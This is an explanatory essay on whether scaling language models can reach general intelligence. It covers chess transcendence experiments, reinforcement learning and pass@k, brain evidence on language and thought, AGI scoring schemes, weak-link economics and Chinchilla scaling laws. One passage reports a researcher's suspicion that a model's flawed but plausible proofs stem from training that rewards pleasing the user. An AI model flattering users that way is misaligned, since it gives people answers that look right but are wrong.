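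The researchers acknowledge that their central claim, that a model trained on such data would acquire the missing abilities, is untested. There are reasons to doubt it. If Polanyi was right that people know more than they can tell, thinking aloud will omit much of what matters. A standard brain scanner averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons over a second or more. The original problem also returns, because a network could learn to predict brain scans by a process quite unlike the one that produced them. Models have meanwhile improved at one of the neglected abilities, with no sign that brain recordings contributed. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7 percent on its newest test of unfamiliar rules, where no leading model had reached 1 percent in March.

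### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the risks of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained on human writing need not be limited to the writers' abilities, though people often assume it is. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. The writer chose two primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model that reads the product first can only predict the primes by factoring it, which nobody can do if the primes are large enough.

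Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to produce. The results section of a scientific article reports what happened in an experiment, and predicting it requires knowing more about the subject than the people who had to run the experiment. A poet may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict one word at a time. Yudkowsky adds that predicting a person's mistakes takes more ability than making them. An actress who can predict someone's exact errors needn't be prone to them herself.

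Some commenters objected to his statement that the model's task is harder than being a human, because it compares a task with a level of ability. They still accepted his conclusion that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level, as did a commenter who expects language models to be a dead end. But training can reward an ability without producing it, and the reward may be tiny. If the primes have 300 digits each, a model that can't factor incurs a loss of about 690 on each pair, measured as −ln *p*. Averaged over ten trillion tokens of training text, each pair adds only 0.00000000007 to the loss, so the model would get almost no reward for learning a factoring method, even if one exists.

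Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that a person is a predictor of what the senses will deliver next in the same sense that a model is a predictor of tokens, yet nobody concludes from this that people can't reason. Neuroscientists still dispute how much of the brain's activity is prediction, but the argument doesn't depend on the answer, because calling something a predictor describes its task, not its abilities.

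Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested whether a predictor can outdo the people it learned from. They trained small transformers to predict the next move in chess games from the website Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The training data contained only the moves and the result of each game, not the board or the rules. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The first two models played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their data.

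They did so only when the researchers had them choose the most probable move almost every time, instead of drawing moves at random according to the probabilities. Suppose that in some position players find the best move 40 percent of the time and otherwise make one of ten different mistakes, each 6 percent of the time. A model that copies these proportions also plays the best move 40 percent of the time, but a model that always picks the most common move plays it every time, because the players' mistakes are spread over so many moves that each is less common than the best one.

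Voting doesn't correct a mistake that most players make, so the model will make it too. The model trained on players rated up to 1500, which is far below master level, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues connect this to a lack of variety in its data. The experiment shows that a model can combine what a crowd already knows, but not that it can find an idea no one in the crowd had. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call the gain from voting "skill denoising". They distinguish it from "skill selection", relying on each expert where that expert is best, and "skill generalization", combining experts' knowledge to solve something that none of them could. They studied all three with simulated experts and found that more diverse data helped.

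Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, came closer to the third kind. They gave five cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements of the distance or direction from a coded city to a known one at least 2,000 kilometers away. Identifying a city requires combining several of these statements. When asked which city a code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56 percent of the time, without writing out any reasoning. It also answered multiple-choice questions about the local food correctly 57 percent of the time when the wrong answers came from neighboring countries.

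In another task, the researchers trained the model on inputs and outputs of unnamed arithmetic functions, one pair at a time, and it could often write the rule afterward, such as "add 14". In a third, they trained it on single coin flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from one that lands heads 80 percent of the time, at 90 percent confidence. The models were poor at stating the right number, but the probabilities they gave indicated which coin they had trained on in 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight of GPT-4. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the same examples into the prompt instead, so it seems to have made the inference during training.

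These results count against the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that models track only which words occur together, because nothing in the training data put "City 50337" next to "Paris". However, the model could already represent all the hidden facts. It had encountered Paris and addition many times, and only had to link a new name to one of them. The method was also unreliable with more complicated structures, such as a mixture of two functions with no names attached. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task in the comparison, as the continuity view would predict, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

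### Three ceilings on what training can teach

Abram Demski used the same experiments in his debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen. His first, simpler argument was that GPT-1 wrote at about the level of an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 at that of an undergraduate, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at the human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that this would be no coincidence, because people wrote the training data. Demski agreed that the reply defeated his argument as he had put it, and pointed instead to ceilings that developers have raised one after another.

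He puts the limit of pretraining alone at what people can produce in large quantities. Developers raised that limit when they began paying people to compare answers, because people can recognize better answers than they can write. The new limit is at best what people can judge, and in practice it is lower because raters often work quickly and in conditions that make careful judgment difficult. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises the limit again, to what a computer can check. A model can then learn to solve problems that no person has solved, as long as a program can check the solution.

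Demski thinks further techniques could take a model to the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from combining what people already know. A larger "inductive closure" also includes the patterns one could infer from that knowledge, as GPT-3.5 inferred the hidden functions, and everything that follows from those patterns.

The first ceiling is probably a little too low, because the chess models outplayed everyone they learned from. The third is high but covers only tasks that a computer can grade, so for other tasks developers have to hope that the skill carries over. The closures are too large to be much use for predicting what a model could reach. Perfect chess, for example, follows from a one-page rulebook, but nobody has worked it out. Knowing which consequences are worth pursuing might be the ability that critics think is missing.

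Demski also had doubts. When he discussed category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, with a model, it explained the textbook material correctly but made basic errors once he asked for something slightly new. Its proofs of new theorems looked plausible but usually assumed the conclusion. He suspected that this came mostly from training that rewards pleasing the user, and he had not yet repeated the test with models that reason at length. This evidence is now dated. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors. One would also expect the third ceiling to be highest in mathematics, because so much of the work can be checked.

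Benson-Tilsen objects that children mostly form the concept of a chair themselves and then attach the word to it, while models take over concepts that people have already formed. If he is right, the set of ideas that can be built from existing concepts could be enormous and still leave out new concepts.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Demski's third ceiling is higher than the others only if reinforcement learning teaches a model something it couldn't already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that so far it had not. They used pass@*k*, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts. If its chance of success on one attempt is *p*, pass@*k* is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time scores 1 percent on pass@1 and 92 percent on pass@256. Pass@1 therefore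 measures how reliable the model is, while pass@256 is closer to a measure of whether it can solve the problem at all.

Across mathematics, programming and problems involving images, the trained models did better on the first attempt. But the base models (the same models before this training) generally overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The table gives one example, a 7-billion-parameter model on 821 competition problems it had not trained on.

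| Training steps | Solved on one attempt (%) | Solved within 256 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Given enough attempts at the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The base model's successes don't seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read its correct answers to the 25 hardest problems it had solved in a set of school mathematics, and for 24 of those problems they found at least one answer with valid reasoning. They concluded that training had made the model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but had also made it lose some others.

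After 150 steps, though, three of the six training methods compared matched or slightly beat the base model within 256 attempts on the same problems. Distillation, in which a small model trains on the written-out solutions of a stronger one, here DeepSeek-R1, improved results at every number of attempts. So text that includes the working can teach reasoning that trial and error did not, which fits the idea that ordinary text leaves out too much of the process. But DeepSeek-R1 had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, starting from a much larger base model.

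Researchers at Nvidia replied within weeks with a method called ProRL. They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wider range of problems, including logic puzzles, and reported that it solved some problems the base model failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the base model had been weak. Coverage narrowed on some mathematics where the base model was already strong, as Yue and colleagues had found. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes the current consensus as a similar middle position, in which reinforcement learning sharpens what the base model can do and may add new abilities near the limit of its competence.

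*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains why the measure could fall even if a model were learning new things. During training, a model typically attempts each problem eight times. A single success in eight suggests a *p* of about 1/8, which makes the chance of failing 256 times in a row about 10⁻¹⁵, so pass@256 can't rise any further for that problem. More training on it only concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often, and also narrows the range of its solutions to other problems. In the paper's experiment, between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, the first-attempt score rose from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

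When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that had gone unsolved in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's score on difficult tests. This is good evidence that the decline comes from the usual training recipe rather than from reinforcement learning itself. It is weaker evidence that training created new abilities, because a model with a 0.1 percent chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about three times in four. The base model could probably solve some of the seemingly unsolvable problems, but only rarely.

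A rare ability may not be so different from a missing one. Making each step more reliable can turn a problem that a model almost never solves into one it usually solves, even though no step is new, as in Douglas and Bricken's arithmetic for long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues for roughly this account, in which reinforcement learning builds new abilities by perfecting smaller ones the model already had. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) also discusses combining skills from pretraining, and says it is unclear how far models can learn completely new ones.

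Studies of the networks' internals haven't settled whether training creates new reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features, patterns of activity linked to reasoning, that were near zero early in training and active by the end. It presents them as reasoning behaviors built from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes nearly the opposite, that training changes which answers come out but not how the network internally represents errors in arithmetic reasoning. Both could be right, since the first finding concerns only 13 features and the second only arithmetic errors.

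People who use a model benefit either way, because a system that solves a problem once in 256 attempts is of little use unless something can pick out the right answer. But whether reinforcement learning can supply a missing process depends on how rare the process is to begin with, since it can only reward what a model happens to do. If the chance of success is one in a billion and the model makes eight attempts at a time, it will need about 125 million rounds, on average, before its first reward. AlphaGo Zero started from random moves and still got a reward in every game it played against itself, because one side always won. Rewarding smaller steps would help a language model too, but someone has to know what the steps are.

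Most of these experiments used open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and modest amounts of training. The leading developers train far larger models for longer, and let them use tools and correct themselves over many turns, a remedy Yue and colleagues proposed. Few outsiders can repeat the comparison on those systems, because most of the developers don't release their base models.

### Language and thought in the brain

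In *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought* (2024), Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed evidence from the brain on how much of thinking uses language. Some people lose nearly all ability to understand or produce sentences after a stroke, a condition called global aphasia. Several people with this condition could still do arithmetic, play chess, solve logic problems and work out what someone else was thinking. In brain scans of healthy people, the areas that respond strongly to sentences respond little or not at all when the same people do sums or logic puzzles. Conversely, some people speak fluently but have great difficulty reasoning.

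Kyle Mahowald, Anna Ivanova and colleagues applied this to AI in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (2024). They distinguish formal competence, knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, using the language to get things done. Functional competence also draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world and social understanding. They judged that models had largely mastered formal competence but were inconsistent at functional competence. They expected a model to need separate mechanisms for the two, either built in or emerging during training. Models have since become much better at reasoning, mainly through training that goes beyond predicting text, which is roughly what one would expect from their distinction.

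Studies listed in the comments under *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* found that the internal activity of language models predicts brain activity in people who are listening or reading, in some cases quite accurately. The post's author replied that this concerns the parts of the brain that process language, not thinking as a whole. So the best evidence that models resemble brains comes from areas that, according to Fedorenko and her colleagues, do little of the reasoning. This seems at first to support the view that a system trained on language acquires only the part of the mind that handles language.

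But a network doesn't have to separate language from other kinds of thinking the way the brain does. To predict text, it has to predict the results of arithmetic, chess and social reasoning as well as grammar. The chess models learned from lists of moves, which contain hardly any language. And the stroke patients had used language for decades before they lost it, so their cases show that an adult can think without words, but not that a child could learn to think as well without them.

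The brain evidence supports a narrower worry. If people do much of their reasoning without words, then even a careful writer has to translate some of it into words, and may leave out steps without knowing it. Abilities that people learn and practice largely in words and symbols, such as algebra or contract law, should then be easier to learn from text than ones they practice without words, such as packing a car or noticing that a colleague is bored. The robot that crossed the warehouse but couldn't load the washing machine fits this pattern, but it is not strong evidence, because developers also have far less data on laundry than on algebra.

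## Can a system have most human abilities and still lack the most important ones?

In a 2026 interview about how near AI was to general intelligence, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and cofounder, said, "I'd say I'm basically 70 to 80% there." R&D World's coverage of the interview doesn't include him saying what this was a percentage of. He may have meant only that he was 70 to 80 percent persuaded, or he may have been thinking of tasks, because he also said that new models had gone from doing about 20 percent of a person's tasks to about 80 percent. Others who use such figures might mean the share of human abilities that models have, or the share of the research that is done.

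These shares can be very different. A learner driver who can steer, signal, park and read every road sign, but can't brake, has most of a driver's abilities and is still not safe on the road. Learning to brake may take only an afternoon, though, so the learner could have little training time left.

The answer also depends on how general intelligence is defined. Brockman expects systems that can do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though still unevenly. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that general intelligence had already arrived, but he required only an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. More copies of such an agent wouldn't supply an ability that every copy lacks, and Huang put the odds of 100,000 of them building Nvidia at zero.

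### Ten abilities at ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt to say what it means for a system to have a given percentage of human abilities. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over about a century by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. Most modern intelligence tests draw on this theory. Each ability is worth ten points, which graders award based on how well a model does on tasks like those in human tests.

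| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. Both models scored zero for memory storage, meaning neither could retain anything new from one session to the next. One sample question is about the plot of a movie that the user showed the model last weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues call this lack "amnesia" and think it may be the most important bottleneck. They warn that a system with a total of 90 and a zero for memory storage would be severely limited, and recommend publishing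 all ten scores along with the total.

The total also depends on how one divides up the mind, and there are several valid ways to do it. Older versions of the theory treat storing and retrieving memories as a single broad ability. If Hendrycks and colleagues had done the same, their list would have nine abilities and GPT-5 would score 61. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a longer list of sixteen broad abilities by the psychologist Kevin McGrew. Five of those concern smell, touch and bodily movement, which Hendrycks and colleagues left out because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors and limbs. Adding these five with scores of zero would lower GPT-5's total to 38. Bakshi faced a similar choice with the 23 requirements for general intelligence, which began as a list of thirty before some were merged.

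### What an average assumes

Suppose a system scores 90 on nine abilities and zero on the tenth. Its average is 81, but its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another in an average, but much less so in a geometric mean.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combines a system's ability scores by raising each one to a power *p*, averaging the results, and taking the *p*-th root. This gives the ordinary average when *p* = 1 and approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches zero. The lower *p* is, the more the weakest scores determine the result. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. By this measure GPT-4 scores 7, compared with an ordinary average of 27, and GPT-5 scores 24, compared with 58 in the edition of the scores that Fourati used.

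This corrects the main fault of the average, but it has its own problems. GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero because the model scored zero on memory storage, yet Fourati reports 16. Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth so that a single zero wouldn't make the whole result zero. Replacing them with one billionth would have given 8.

The stricter measure depends even more on how one divides the mind into abilities. GPT-5 got 70 percent of the points for reasoning. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean of the parts of reasoning would lower this to 19 percent, because the model scored zero on adaptation, the ability to work out a hidden sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Its score for hearing would fall from 60 percent to almost zero, partly because it couldn't follow a rhythm. If one divides abilities finely enough, nearly everyone scores zero on at least one.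 A blind person would have a geometric mean of zero across the ten abilities, since vision is one of them, even though blind people have general intelligence.

A strict score can also be easier to inflate. Fourati considers a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 percent on memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its average rises by three points, but its geometric mean goes from 16 to about 55. A developer might get those points with little work. An assistant that saves notes and pastes them into later prompts can recall a grocery list, another of the sample questions, although its parameters haven't changed and it has learned nothing in the usual sense.

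Fourati points out that GPT-5's score of 24 percent is close to the 10 to 18 percent it scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. This is weak support, because percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance. Fourati accepts that no single number can capture general intelligence.

Both kinds of mean also give the same result whichever ability is at zero. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) argues that equal weighting is itself a claim that all abilities matter equally. A slow system can still learn and reason, but one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. Reynolds suggests giving more weight to the abilities that correlate most strongly with general intelligence in people, and adjusting somewhat for which abilities depend on others. An illustrative set of weights gives reasoning 14 percent, memory storage 7 percent and speed 6 percent.

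Those weights raise GPT-5's score from 57 to 64. Reynolds began by complaining that equal weights penalize a total lack of memory too little, but the proposed weights penalize it even less. This happens because the human data describe differences between people, and nearly everyone can store new memories. An ability that everyone has can't explain why some people do better than others, even if they all depend on it. In the comments on his 2023 post, Benson-Tilsen similarly writes that differences between people reveal less about what matters in human intelligence, because almost all children probably have almost all of it. Reynolds calls the weights a starting point and wants experiments on AI systems to replace them.

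### Do the tests measure the abilities?

We can take these scores at face value only if each test measures the ability it is named after, a property psychologists call construct validity. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) argues that AI researchers often take it for granted. A model may have seen the questions in training, or the answer key may contain errors. Changing the names in an arithmetic problem can noticeably change how well models do. People who use a model to file their taxes care whether it can do the mathematics on their tax return, not how it scores on a mathematics test.

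Psychologists deal with this by comparing many tests. If the same people tend to do well on a group of tests, a shared ability may be responsible, and a statistical method called factor analysis estimates how much each test depends on it. When researchers applied this method to language models, it often produced one dominant factor that mostly tracked how many parameters a model had. Kearns built a version in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores, with some error. It fit scores from a public leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis did. On tests it had not been fitted to, it also predicted results better than a method based on scaling laws.

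Model size predicts many test scores, which fits the continuity view. But comparing models can't reveal an ability that all of them lack. Similarly, comparing people makes memory storage look unimportant because they differ little in it.

Critics who name a missing ability face the same difficulty when they design a test for it. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, urged Benson-Tilsen to name things that AI would not do soon, in terms clear enough for someone to judge. One of Benson-Tilsen's answers was to match current language models with 1/300 as much training data. He then noticed that someone could get around this by training a small network on the internal activity of a large one. The small network would need little data, but only because the large one had already learned from the full amount. He wrote that he wouldn't count this, and that people would then accuse him of moving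 the goalposts.

People can pass a test in a way its designer didn't foresee, but if a critic can reject any success afterward, the claim can't be checked. Hendrycks and colleagues try to avoid the first problem by specifying tasks instead of fixed sets of questions, and by advising graders to rephrase questions or use new ones. This makes it harder to pass by memorizing answers, but leaves more to the graders' judgment.

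### The economics of weak links

Economists have studied what happens when a result depends on every part. In 1986 a rubber seal called an O-ring failed and the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart. The Scaffold's *the work that remains* remarks that even if 99 percent of the parts worked, nobody would call the flight 99 percent successful. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory after the seal. In his model, the quality of a product depends on the qualities of all its tasks, multiplied together. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

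Suppose a job has 21 steps that must all succeed, and a system does 20 of them correctly 99 percent of the time and the other one 30 percent of the time. Its average reliability is about 96 percent, but it finishes the job only 24.5 percent of the time (0.99²⁰ × 0.3). Raising the 20 good steps to 99.9 percent would increase that to 29 percent, while raising only the weak step to 90 percent would increase it to 74 percent. Knowing that the system does 20 of the 21 steps well gives little indication of which improvement is worth more.

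*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to jobs in which the quality of each task affects the value of the others. Many forecasts estimate how exposed a job is to AI by adding up the tasks that AI could do. In the paper's model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so if a machine does half of the tasks, the worker can spend twice as long on each of the others and do them better. The remaining tasks become more valuable, and the worker's income can rise. The paper concludes that forecasts based on average exposure overstate how many workers AI will displace from such jobs.

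Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a less extreme model for whole economies. It depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below one, every task is essential. At 0.5, if all tasks have equal weight, total output is the harmonic mean of the outputs of the tasks:

1/*Y* = the average of 1/*Y*ᵢ over all tasks

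If every task starts with an output of 1, the total is also 1. Now suppose AI makes the output of 90 percent of the tasks unlimited. For those tasks 1/*Y*ᵢ falls to zero, so the average of 1/*Y*ᵢ across all tasks is 0.1 and total output is 10. It can't go higher until the output of the other tasks increases.

The harmonic mean is Fourati's formula with *p* = −1. In general, an elasticity of σ corresponds to *p* = (σ − 1)/σ, so taking an ordinary average of ability scores assumes an infinite elasticity, as if enough mathematics could replace any amount of memory. Economists can estimate elasticities from wages and prices, but no comparable data show how far one mental ability can replace another. The result depends heavily on the elasticity; with 90 percent of tasks unlimited, output rises about twofold at an elasticity of 0.25 and a thousandfold at 0.75.

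The tenfold limit also assumes that people do no more of the remaining tasks than before. If everyone whose work AI had taken over moved to those tasks and was equally good at them, each task would get ten times as much labor, and output would rise a hundredfold.

Jones and Tonetti find weak links in past growth as well. They estimate that 87 percent of the productivity growth in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened if machines had improved as they did but taken over no new tasks. To find out which tasks machines had taken over each year, they asked ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic", so the figure is uncertain. It suggests that making machines better at what they already do has mattered less than extending them to new tasks. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people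 still decide which matrix to invert. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than computers had in the 1970s, but people's productivity has grown far less than that.

According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, even infinite productivity in software would raise economic output by only about 2 percent. In their model of AI as a whole, growth reaches just 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once AI has taken over the last weak links.

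Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links account for most of the disagreement between economists and people at AI companies. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed set of tasks and AI that isn't very general. It predicts growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario. If AI can soon do everything a person can, no weak links will remain that depend on people. Jones and Tonetti's model shows how much a missing ability would slow growth, but it can't show whether AI will lack one.

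### Search engines and the tenth component

Benson-Tilsen compares language models to search engines. When search engines appeared, a computer that had never produced a poem could suddenly display one by Billy Collins after a few keystrokes. Someone who only counted what computers could do would have recorded a great advance in writing poetry. Nobody made this mistake, because everyone knew Collins had written the poem. Benson-Tilsen thinks people make it with language models because they talk about "capabilities" in general without asking where each one comes from. He adds that training on easily checked tasks makes the models look especially impressive.

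The comparison with search engines shows that computers can become much more capable without getting closer to general intelligence, but it doesn't show that language models are like search engines. A search engine will probably find no poem about a broken dishwasher in the style of a tax form, while a language model will write one. So the model isn't just retrieving a poem, although it may still be combining other people's ideas.

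People who expect fast progress instead compare general intelligence to a technology that needs ten components, nine of which engineers have worked out one by one over several decades. The lack of any progress on the tenth would be a strange reason to call the technology distant. They accept that current systems completely lack something necessary, but still conclude that general intelligence may be near. The nine components may also make the last one easier to find. A rough idea that would have been useless in 1990 might be enough when someone can try it on a powerful network.

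The conclusion depends on the tenth component. If it is about as hard as the others, having nine out of ten means 90 percent of the work is done. But engineers tend to do the easy parts first. If each component takes twice as long as the one before, the first nine take 511 units of time and the tenth takes 512, so the work is just under half done. Bar-Hillel made this complaint about the last 20 percent of machine translation. The tenth component may also turn out to be several, as people often discover when they start building. The count also assumes that all nine belong to the technology in question, but a component can be misidentified, as a search engine might have been if people had counted it as part of a machine poet.

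### When a missing ability hardly matters

A system that lacks an important human ability can still matter a great deal. The tenfold limit in the model of weak links is disappointing only when compared with unlimited growth. Jones puts American economic growth at roughly 2 percent a year over the past 150 years, and at that rate output takes about 116 years to grow tenfold. If AI achieved that in twenty years and then went no further because it lacked one ability, it would still have changed the world more than almost any earlier invention.

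Many uses of AI don't require the missing ability. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, said in a talk at the Royal Society that his favorite AI system was AlphaFold 3, which predicts how the atoms in proteins and other biological molecules are arranged. It would score close to zero on nearly all of the ten abilities, yet many biologists use it every day. Marcus concluded that "maybe we don't need AGI right now".

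People can also change a job so that it no longer requires what a machine lacks, just as a driver who can't change gear can buy an automatic car. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, model jobs as sequences of steps and find that a firm may do best by letting AI handle a chain of several steps in a row. The chain can include a step that a person would do better, because handing the work over and taking it back has a cost. In this model, a small improvement in the AI can have a large effect by letting the firm join two chains into one.

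Developers make up for models' lack of lasting memory by putting huge amounts of text into each prompt, and for their unreliable recall by connecting them to a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality. They add that long prompts are expensive and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. But people also rely on notebooks and libraries, and we don't consider them less capable for it. A workaround is good enough if it works for the job. Written notes are fine for a grocery list, but less useful to someone learning to tell by touch when bread dough is ready.

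A missing ability may also do little to prevent a system from causing harm. People building a secure bank have to get every part right, but an attacker needs only one weak part. Jones therefore thinks weak links delay the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks. A system that is superhuman at software and poor at everything else could help someone attack the financial system. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise note that AI capable of cyberwarfare or of creating a pandemic could arrive before general intelligence.

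### How to measure an ability's importance

The most direct way to find out how much an ability matters is to remove it or add it and see what else changes. Reynolds distinguishes three ways an ability can be central. Other abilities may need it to develop, they may get worse when it gets worse, or it may make the whole system more reliable. An ability can be central in one of these ways but not another. For instance, losing speed makes a system worse at many things, but extra speed doesn't help it retain what it has learned.

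Reynolds notes that it would be unethical to remove abilities from people, but injuries and surgery have sometimes done so. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of both temporal lobes of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterward Molaison could hold a conversation but would forget it within minutes. Two years later he scored an above-average 112 on an intelligence test, yet he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. If someone with such a serious disability can score well on an intelligence test, a system with a similarly serious deficit could also get a high total on ten abilities. But Molaison had formed lasting memories normally for 27 years and kept most of what he had learned. His case shows how much an adult needs that ability, but not how much the rest of his mind depended on it while he was growing up. Language models are somewhat similar, since they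 learn an enormous amount in training and then stop.

Such experiments are easier with AI systems. DeepMind, for example, ran AlphaGo Zero without its search procedure. Researchers can also turn off a model's notes, its search tool or its written-out reasoning. Reynolds also proposes teaching a system something, closing the session, and testing it again after a day or more without giving it the earlier text. A system that only appeared to learn would do no better than it did before it was taught.

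Removing an ability shows whether a system can do without it, but can exaggerate the ability's importance. In the job with 21 steps, removing any one step reduces the chance of success to zero, so all 21 look equally important. Improving them one at a time shows that the unreliable step limits the system, and is therefore the one most worth working on now.

New models provide some evidence about how models improve, but it is hard to interpret because many things change at once. Brockman described an engineer at OpenAI who couldn't get one model to do difficult systems programming. The next version built what he wanted from a design document. Brockman said progress comes "slowly, slowly, slowly, all at once". A sudden jump like this could happen because the new version gained a missing ability or, as in Douglas and Bricken's arithmetic, because every step became a little more reliable.

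Researchers could test whether a model lacks an ability, even one they don't know how to build, by having a person supply it. The model would do a month-long project while an expert helped in only one way, such as reminding it of what it had learned the week before or telling it when to abandon a plan. Researchers would then compare the results with how the same model did alone and how it did when the expert could help in any way. If an hour of reminders a week helped nearly as much as unlimited help, memory would be the main thing missing for that project. If no single kind of help did much, the model might lack several abilities at once, or one that the researchers had not thought of.

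## Do scaling laws or impossibility proofs show whether scale is enough?

Some people hope to settle the question with mathematics instead of testing abilities one by one. Supporters of the continuity view point to formulas that predict how a model's loss falls as developers add parameters and data. These formulas predict loss well, but they don't predict abilities. A group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists has published what they call a proof that learning from data can't feasibly produce a human-like mind. As far as anyone has shown, the proof covers a harder problem than the one AI developers face.

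### The scaling law

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind, where Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models of various sizes on various amounts of text. In 2022 they fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *A*/*N*ᵃ is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and *B*/*D*ᵇ is the extra loss from having too little data. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can be sure which name will follow "Dear" at the start of a letter.

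The published values of *E*, *A*, *B* and the exponents turned out to be inaccurate. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from the positions and colors of dots in a graph, and found that the formula fit them badly. Hoffmann's team had let its fitting program stop too early and had rounded one exponent too much. The corrected formula is:

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

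Hoffmann's team also trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on about 1.4 trillion tokens of text. The table shows the corrected formula's results for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data.

| Part of the loss | Chinchilla | Ten times the parameters and data |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable text (*E*) | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Too few parameters | 0.082 | 0.037 |
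| Too little data | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Total | 1.974 | 1.886 |

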